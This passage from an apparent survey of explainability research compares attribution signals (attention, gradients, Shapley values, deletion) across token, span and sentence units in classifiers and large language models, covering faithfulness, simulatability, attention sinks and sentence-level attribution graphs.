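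At least some of the signals behind the larger spread on SNLI perform better than chance. Span interactions beat the random baseline in 11 of the 12 cases when scored as whole pairs, compared with 7 at the token level. Attention does especially well on SNLI, where it beats random spans by 24 points with BERT and 19 with BART. Replacing it with Integrated Gradients removes most of that advantage.

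The token-pair scores on FEVER are low, and several are below chance. With BART, for instance, only Integrated Gradients beats random pairs. The spread for token pairs is large in BERT because one signal does much better than chance while another does worse.

The formula seems to count a link only when both spans match exactly, which would make scoring whole pairs strict. People often disagree by this standard too. On SNLI, 52% of the distinct high-level pairs were each marked by only one of the three annotators. Part of the spread may therefore come from span borders that differ by a word or two, rather than from differences in the evidence the signals identify.

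### Faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues counted changes in the predicted label instead of drops in its probability. For comprehensiveness, they masked the selected tokens and recorded how often the label changed. For sufficiency, they masked everything else. Their printed formula for sufficiency counts unchanged labels, which would make higher scores better, but in their charts they treat lower scores as better.

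There were 12 comparisons of the three units, one for each combination of model, dataset and signal. Single tokens were the most comprehensive in seven and token pairs in five. Span interactions always beat random selections but were never the most comprehensive, probably because spans include neighbouring words that have little effect on the prediction. Each explanation may contain only a fixed number of tokens, so these words take the place of more important ones.

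Span interactions did better on sufficiency, coming first in seven of 12 comparisons, while single tokens came first in three. If the units were equally good and the comparisons independent, a given unit would have about a 7% chance of coming first in at least seven. On FEVER, single tokens consistently beat random selections, but span interactions did not.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues had already found that attention-based spans were often sufficient but not always comprehensive. But in their test, random phrases were much more comprehensive than the top three span interactions, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found. The two studies measured comprehensiveness and chose random text differently, which may explain the conflict.

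These counts show which unit did best for each signal, but not how much the signals differed. No signal was best on every measure. Sun and colleagues report that attention gave the most comprehensive single-token explanations for BERT, while Shapley values did so for BART. They found no clear pattern among the signals for sufficiency. One of their core findings is that the attribution method strongly affects most measures for all three units.

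### Simulatability and complexity

Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's output. In place of a person, Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict the original model's label from the input and its explanation, then compared it with a model trained without explanations. In the main version, symbols in the text marked the selected tokens or spans.

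Complexity measures how evenly the scores are spread over the parts of an explanation. If pᵢ is part i's share of the total absolute score, complexity is the entropy −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when one part has the entire score and ln n when n parts have equal scores. The researchers think explanations with lower complexity may be easier to understand.

The table gives the spread across signals for both measures. Simulatability is in F1 points.

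| Model and dataset | Simulatability: tokens, pairs, spans | Complexity: tokens, pairs, spans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.7, 1.3, 2.2 | 0.44, 0.87, 0.99 |
| BERT, FEVER | 2.2, 1.7, 1.4 | 0.54, 0.08, 0.68 |
| BART, SNLI | 6.8, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.09, 0.40, 0.30 |
| BART, FEVER | 6.0, 4.2, 5.4 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.65 |

Simulatability varies less across signals with span interactions than with single tokens in three of the four settings, with an average spread of 2.6 points compared with 4.2. The effect is clearest for BART on SNLI. With single tokens, the second model's F1 score ranges from 81.4 for attention to 88.2 for Shapley values, while with span interactions it ranges only from 86.5 to 87.8. Grouping therefore makes the choice of signal much less important here, and lowers the best score by only 0.4 points.

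This result depends on how the second model receives the explanation. When Sun and colleagues added the selected text to the end of the input, the spread for BART on SNLI was 1.6 points for single tokens and 2.5 for span interactions. Across the four settings, the average spread was still smaller for spans, at 2.0 points compared with 2.9 for single tokens.

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. The researchers split 4,000 test inputs into training, development and test sets for the second model. If the test set had 1,000 inputs, an F1 score near 85 would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. With independent errors of that size, the highest and lowest scores of three equally good signals would differ by about 1.9 points on average. The researchers also did not test randomly marked words, so part of the benefit of marking spans may not depend on which spans the signal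 selects.

Token pairs had an even smaller average spread than span interactions in both formats. The greater consistency may therefore come from linking the two parts of the input rather than from grouping neighbouring words.

The results also don't support recommending one signal for spans in general. Sun and colleagues write that Integrated Gradients consistently gave the best simulatability for span interactions, but their scores for the main version show this only for BERT on SNLI. For BART, Shapley values scored best and Integrated Gradients scored worst on both datasets.

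Grouping has the opposite effect on complexity, where the spread is larger for span interactions than for single tokens in all four settings. For BERT on SNLI, the entropy of span interactions is 1.11 with attention and 2.10 with Integrated Gradients, which correspond to about three and eight equally scored parts. An explanation based on attention would therefore seem to point to a few decisive links, while one based on Integrated Gradients would seem to draw on many links, even though both explain the same model.

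## Sentence and passage attribution in large language models

Most classifiers in the earlier experiments assigned one label to a short text. A large language model may take a prompt of 10,000 tokens and generate an answer of 500, which makes 5 million pairs of prompt and answer tokens. At 25 tokens per sentence, the same text has only 8,000 pairs of prompt and answer sentences, and explaining one answer sentence takes 400 scores.

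Larger units also reduce the computation that some signals need. Deleting each prompt token in turn would take 10,000 runs of the model, while deleting each sentence would take 400. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* estimates that the computation for its scores also grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens.

### From token pairs to sentence scores

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz start with a matrix that scores the influence of every earlier token on every generated token. They then score a prompt sentence against an answer sentence by averaging the scores of the prompt sentence's tokens on the answer sentence's tokens.

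Suppose a prompt consists of the sentences "Rivers rose" and "Shops closed", and the answer is "Roads flooded". Each pair of sentences has a 2-by-2 block of scores. The scores below are invented.

| Signal and answer token | Rivers | rose | Shops | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, "Roads" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attention, "flooded" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Gradient, "Roads" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
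| Gradient, "flooded" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

"Rivers" has the highest total under attention, and "rose" has the highest under the gradient. But both signals give the first sentence an average of 0.80/4 = 0.20 and the second 0.40/4 = 0.10, so they agree completely at the sentence level. If the gradient scores for "Shops" were each 0.40 instead of 0.10, the second sentence would average 0.25 and rank first. Averaging removes only the disagreement within a block, so the two signals can still rank sentences differently.

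*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) averages attention-based scores over the answer tokens but adds them up within each prompt sentence, which favours long sentences. Deleting whole sentences requires no rule for combining token scores, so replacing attention with deletion can change the grouping as well as the signal.

### Averaged attention and learned attention

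Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare four ways of scoring the same parts of a text, first with single tokens as the units and then with sentences:

- Average attention takes the mean of the attention weights over all heads and layers.
- The gradient score adds up the L1 norms of the gradients for the tokens in a unit.
- The deletion estimate works like LIME, with between 32 and 256 deletions for each answer.
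- Attribution with Attention (AT2), their own method, learns how much to rely on each attention head.

If Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to unit s, the AT2 score of s is Σₕ θₕAₕ(s). The weights θₕ are the same for every input. To learn them, the researchers took 2,000 examples, made 32 versions of each with random deletions, and fitted the weights to predict how the deletions changed the probability of the answer. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but AT2 can then explain new answers without further deletions.

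They tested the methods in two ways. First, they removed the five highest-scoring units and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. Second, they removed random sets of units, summed the scores of the remaining units, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. The first test concerns only the top of the ranking, while the second depends on all the scores. Five sentences contain far more text than five tokens, so the first test cannot show whether sentences or tokens make better explanations.

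The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and questions about supplied texts. It also used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, for which the units included parts of its intermediate reasoning. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients with both tokens and sentences, and about as well as the deletion estimate. Average attention did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. The paper charts the scores without giving exact values, so readers can't precisely compare the spread for tokens and sentences.

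Earlier work by Cohen-Wang and others, which used sentences as units, found that average attention came close to deletion for some models but was very inaccurate for others. Grouping by sentence therefore does not make attention a reliable substitute for deletion. Grouping by passage doesn't seem to either. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring passages in the input to a question-answering model, the answers improved more with passages chosen by AT2 than with those chosen by average attention.

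In one randomly chosen news article, about Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, AT2 and the deletion estimate each marked five sentences as important for part of a summary by Phi-3.5-mini. They shared three, a Jaccard overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. Average attention marked three sentences and shared only one with the deletion estimate, an overlap of 1/7, or 0.14. One of the two that the deletion estimate did not mark was a joke about a possible film sequel.

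AT2 has an advantage in these tests because it learned its weights from deletions, which the tests also use. Its agreement with the deletion estimate is therefore not independent confirmation, but it does show that attention weights contain enough information to predict many effects of deletion, and that a plain average loses much of that information. AT2 cannot represent cases where two sentences matter only together. It may also credit evidence for a word the model did not write, since a model undecided between "cat" and "dog" may attend to evidence for both.

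### Why averaging may not remove attention sinks

Attention sinks near the start of the prompt may be one reason average attention fails. Suppose a prompt has 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, the first token gets half of the attention, and the one relevant sentence gets a total of 0.2. The first sentence then averages at least 0.5/20 = 0.025, and the relevant sentence averages 0.2/20 = 0.01. Averaging divides both totals by 20, so the first sentence still scores higher. If the prompt instead began with a four-token heading, the heading would average at least 0.5/4 = 0.125, and the gap would be even larger.

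Averaging works better when the unwanted attention is spread evenly over the sentences. Suppose there are 50 sentences of 20 tokens each. The full stop in each sentence gets 0.01 of the attention, each other token in the relevant sentence gets 0.005, and each other token elsewhere gets 0.0004. The 50 highest-scoring tokens are then all full stops, but the relevant sentence still ranks first, with a total of 0.105 compared with about 0.018 for any other sentence.

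Averaging over heads has a similar weakness, because a few useful heads count for little if most heads attend to the sink. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that a subset of heads concentrates on the relevant records in a long counting task, although individual heads attend more to certain positions. Learned weights can favour such heads, but if a useful head also attends to the first token, its sink remains in the score. One could leave out the first token, or subtract the attention each sentence receives when an unrelated question follows the same text. The subtraction would cancel a sink that has the same weight in both cases.

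### Finding one sentence in a long prompt

*ICE*'s experiments left open whether longer texts bring signals closer together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, examine a different effect of length, which is whether attribution methods still find the relevant text. They hide a made-up password in a long unrelated passage and ask the model for it. After checking that the model answers correctly, they calculate

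hit ratio = score of the system prompt, password sentence and question / total score,

where the system prompt is the opening text that gives the model general instructions. The methods include attention rollout, plain gradients, gradient times input, a Shapley method and AT2, and most of the experiments use LLaMA-2-7B.

More than half of the total score went to irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts, and more than 90% did at 10,000 tokens. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same score.

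An explanation can highlight the right words and still have a low hit ratio. Suppose a prompt contains 100 relevant tokens, each scoring ten times as high as each irrelevant token. The hit ratio is 1,000/1,500 = 67% with 500 irrelevant tokens, 20% with 4,000 and 9% with 10,000. In all three cases, the relevant tokens are the 100 highest-scoring ones, and the password sentence has a higher average score than any irrelevant sentence. AT2 could therefore have a low hit ratio in a long prompt but still do well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the top five units.

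The hit ratio can also be misleadingly high. The first token belongs to the system prompt, which counts as relevant, so a method that gave its entire score to an attention sink at that token would get 100%. Ranking sentences without the system prompt and the question would test more strictly whether a method had found the password.

In an example with about 1,000 tokens, AT2 gave considerable weight to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of" in the irrelevant passage. Learned head weights evidently do not remove all of attention's bias toward particular tokens. Scoring whole sentences might hide much of this error, since nearly every sentence contains such words, but Zhang and colleagues scored only individual tokens.

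They also changed the model's attention directly. When a prompt contained three conflicting passwords, the model tended to choose the first. Increasing attention to the second password raised its probability from about 14% to 40% and made it the model's answer. Attention to a passage can therefore strongly affect the output, even if the original attention weights are a poor guide to which passages mattered.

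### Influence that passes through earlier sentences

A model may use the prompt indirectly in a long answer. It might first write down a number from the prompt and later base its conclusion on what it wrote. An attribution that covers only the prompt would miss this intermediate step.

Walker and Ewetz represent the steps as a graph in which each generated sentence receives influence from all earlier sentences. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. Suppose the first generated sentence gets 0.8 of its influence from prompt sentence A and 0.2 from B, and the conclusion gets 0.1 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.7 from the first generated sentence. B has more direct influence on the conclusion than A, but including the influence that passes through the first generated sentence gives A a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 and B a total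 of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34.

The researchers compared direct scores with graph scores for five methods. Two use Integrated Gradients, one alone and one multiplied by attention. Two others replace a whole sentence with end-of-text symbols, then one measures the fall in the answer's log-probability and the other measures the change in all the next-token probabilities. The fifth, ReAGent, replaces text with another language model's suggestions.

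To test faithfulness, they removed prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the answer's probability. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell sooner. The table shows the results for maths word problems, with the direct score first and the graph score second.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
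|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.257, 0.229 | 0.429, 0.412 | 0.310, 0.297 | 0.204, 0.196 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.268, 0.239 | 0.429, 0.409 | 0.315, 0.302 | 0.223, 0.218 |
| Sentence replacement, log-probability | 0.289, 0.213 | 0.285, 0.221 | 0.238, 0.184 | 0.195, 0.154 |
| Sentence replacement, all probabilities | 0.233, 0.208 | 0.238, 0.222 | 0.224, 0.198 | 0.161, 0.158 |
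| ReAGent | 0.283, 0.204 | 0.277, 0.218 | 0.248, 0.186 | 0.202, 0.149 |
| Spread | 0.056, 0.035 | 0.191, 0.194 | 0.091, 0.118 | 0.062, 0.069 |

The graph improves every method in the table but reduces the spread only for Llama 3B. Across the four models and all three datasets, the average spread is 0.094 for direct scores and 0.089 for graph scores. The spread falls in 7 of the 12 model-dataset pairs and rises in 5. Tracing indirect influence therefore made the explanations more faithful on this measure but not much less dependent on the method.

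These methods are not interchangeable even when the units are sentences, since the choice of method changes the area by 0.19 on Llama 8B. But the study did not repeat the test on tokens, so it does not show whether grouping tokens into sentences reduced the spread between methods. It also has no results for attention alone. Multiplying Integrated Gradients by attention changes the direct score by only 0.009 on average and by at most 0.025, but this is weak evidence of what would happen if attention replaced gradients completely.

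The two sentence-replacement methods may score better both because they match the test more closely and because they give a better signal. Like the test, they replace sentences with end-of-text symbols. They also score whole sentences directly, whereas the gradient methods average over blocks of tokens.

A second test uses maths problems with added distractor sentences. It measures coverage, the proportion of the original sentences whose share of the total score is between 0.5/g and 1.5/g, where g is the number of original sentences. With direct scores, Integrated Gradients had a coverage of 0.55 for Llama 3B and 0.16 for Llama 8B. Sentence replacement based on log-probability had 0.24 and 0.26 for the same models. Which method looks better therefore depends on the model, even within the same family.

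The graph reduced the average spread in coverage from 0.29 to 0.21, but coverage can be high even when an explanation doesn't distinguish between sentences. In the paper's main example, original sentences alternate with distractors. With five original sentences and four distractors, equal scores would give each sentence a share of 1/9, or 0.11. The target range is 0.10 to 0.30, so this uninformative explanation would get a perfect coverage of 1. Coverage may therefore be higher after tracing partly because the graph spreads scores more evenly.

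*Tokengeist* applies a similar idea to conversations with AI agents. Its units are turns, and it traces each intermediate turn back through the earlier ones. On the TauBench dataset, average attention and AT2 found on average 18% of the correct source turns without tracing and 87% with it.

The choice of signal made less difference once the method traced these steps. Across four models, links found with attention had F1 scores of 65.7 to 73.0 against the correct links, while a deletion-based version scored 65.1 to 67.0, so the two signals differed by less than 8 points for any one model. Much of this similarity may come from the structure of the conversations. With tracing, a method that compared only the meaning of the turns, without using the model's internals, still found 76.5% of the correct sources on TauBench. High scores on this task are therefore weak evidence that a signal reflects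 what happened inside the model.

### Answers that show whether the model used the context

A language model can answer a question from the supplied text or from what it learned in training. Suppose the text says that a fictional company moved to Lyon. If the model answers "Lyon", it almost certainly used the text, and a faithful explanation should mark that statement. If the answer is a well-known fact, the model may have ignored the text even though the answer appears there.

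*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) builds on this distinction. It creates four scenarios in which the researchers already know how the model uses the context, so they can check explanations against that knowledge instead of relying on deletion scores. They test four methods, including deletion and MechLight, a method they adapted from research on how models work internally.

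Sun reports in the thesis chapter on this work that MechLight did best in all four scenarios, in an evaluation covering four datasets and five language models. The choice of method therefore affected accuracy even when the researchers knew how the model had used the context. This result does not show how far apart the methods were. It also concerns highlights in general, so it does not show whether sentences are more stable than tokens.

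### Written explanations built from attention

Some systems turn attributions into prose, which can make the original signal hard to see. One is the fact-checking system mentioned earlier from Sun's thesis. It is called CLUE, and Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. Given a claim and two or more pieces of evidence, it works in four steps:

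- CLUE measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
- It selects the attention head in the final layer that seems most important for the answer and uses the head's weights to build span interactions by Louvain clustering.
- Another language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair of spans as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
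- The original model receives the three highest-scoring pairs and writes an explanation based on them. A second version also steers 100 attention heads towards these spans while the model writes.

The spans are often fragments. In a manual check of 150 pairs, 105 contained two-token spans, and 35 had at least one incomplete or unclear span, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 129 of the 150 pairs correctly. The written explanations mentioned 13 of the 21 mislabelled pairs, so fluent explanations can include errors from the spans and labels.

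To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. The average correlation was −0.094 for a prompt without supplied spans, 0.027 for CLUE and 0.062 for CLUE with steering. Both CLUE versions improved on the prompt without spans, but a correlation of 0.062 accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation. The significance tests treat 12 altered versions of each input as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

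In a study, 12 people ranked three explanations, two of them from different versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation ranked first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion, and 68% of the time for overall quality. Random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The two versions of CLUE had nearly the same average rank for overall quality and helpfulness, so these ratings don't show a clear preference between them.

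Sun, Warren and colleagues tested CLUE with other language models, a different model for labelling the pairs, and inputs with three pieces of evidence, but they used attention to find the spans in all of these experiments. They report no version that uses gradients or deletion, so their results don't show how much CLUE's explanations depend on the choice of signal. A different signal could change both the borders of the spans and which three pairs the model receives.

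The written explanations could also seem stable because the model leaves out much of what it receives. In the main experiments, the explanations mentioned between 8% and 44% of the supplied span pairs. If two signals supplied different pairs and the model left out most of them, the explanations might be almost identical. A useful test would build spans from attention, from gradients and at random, then compare the written explanations and their faithfulness. The random version would show how much of CLUE's improvement depends on finding the right spans and how much comes from giving the model specific phrases to discuss.
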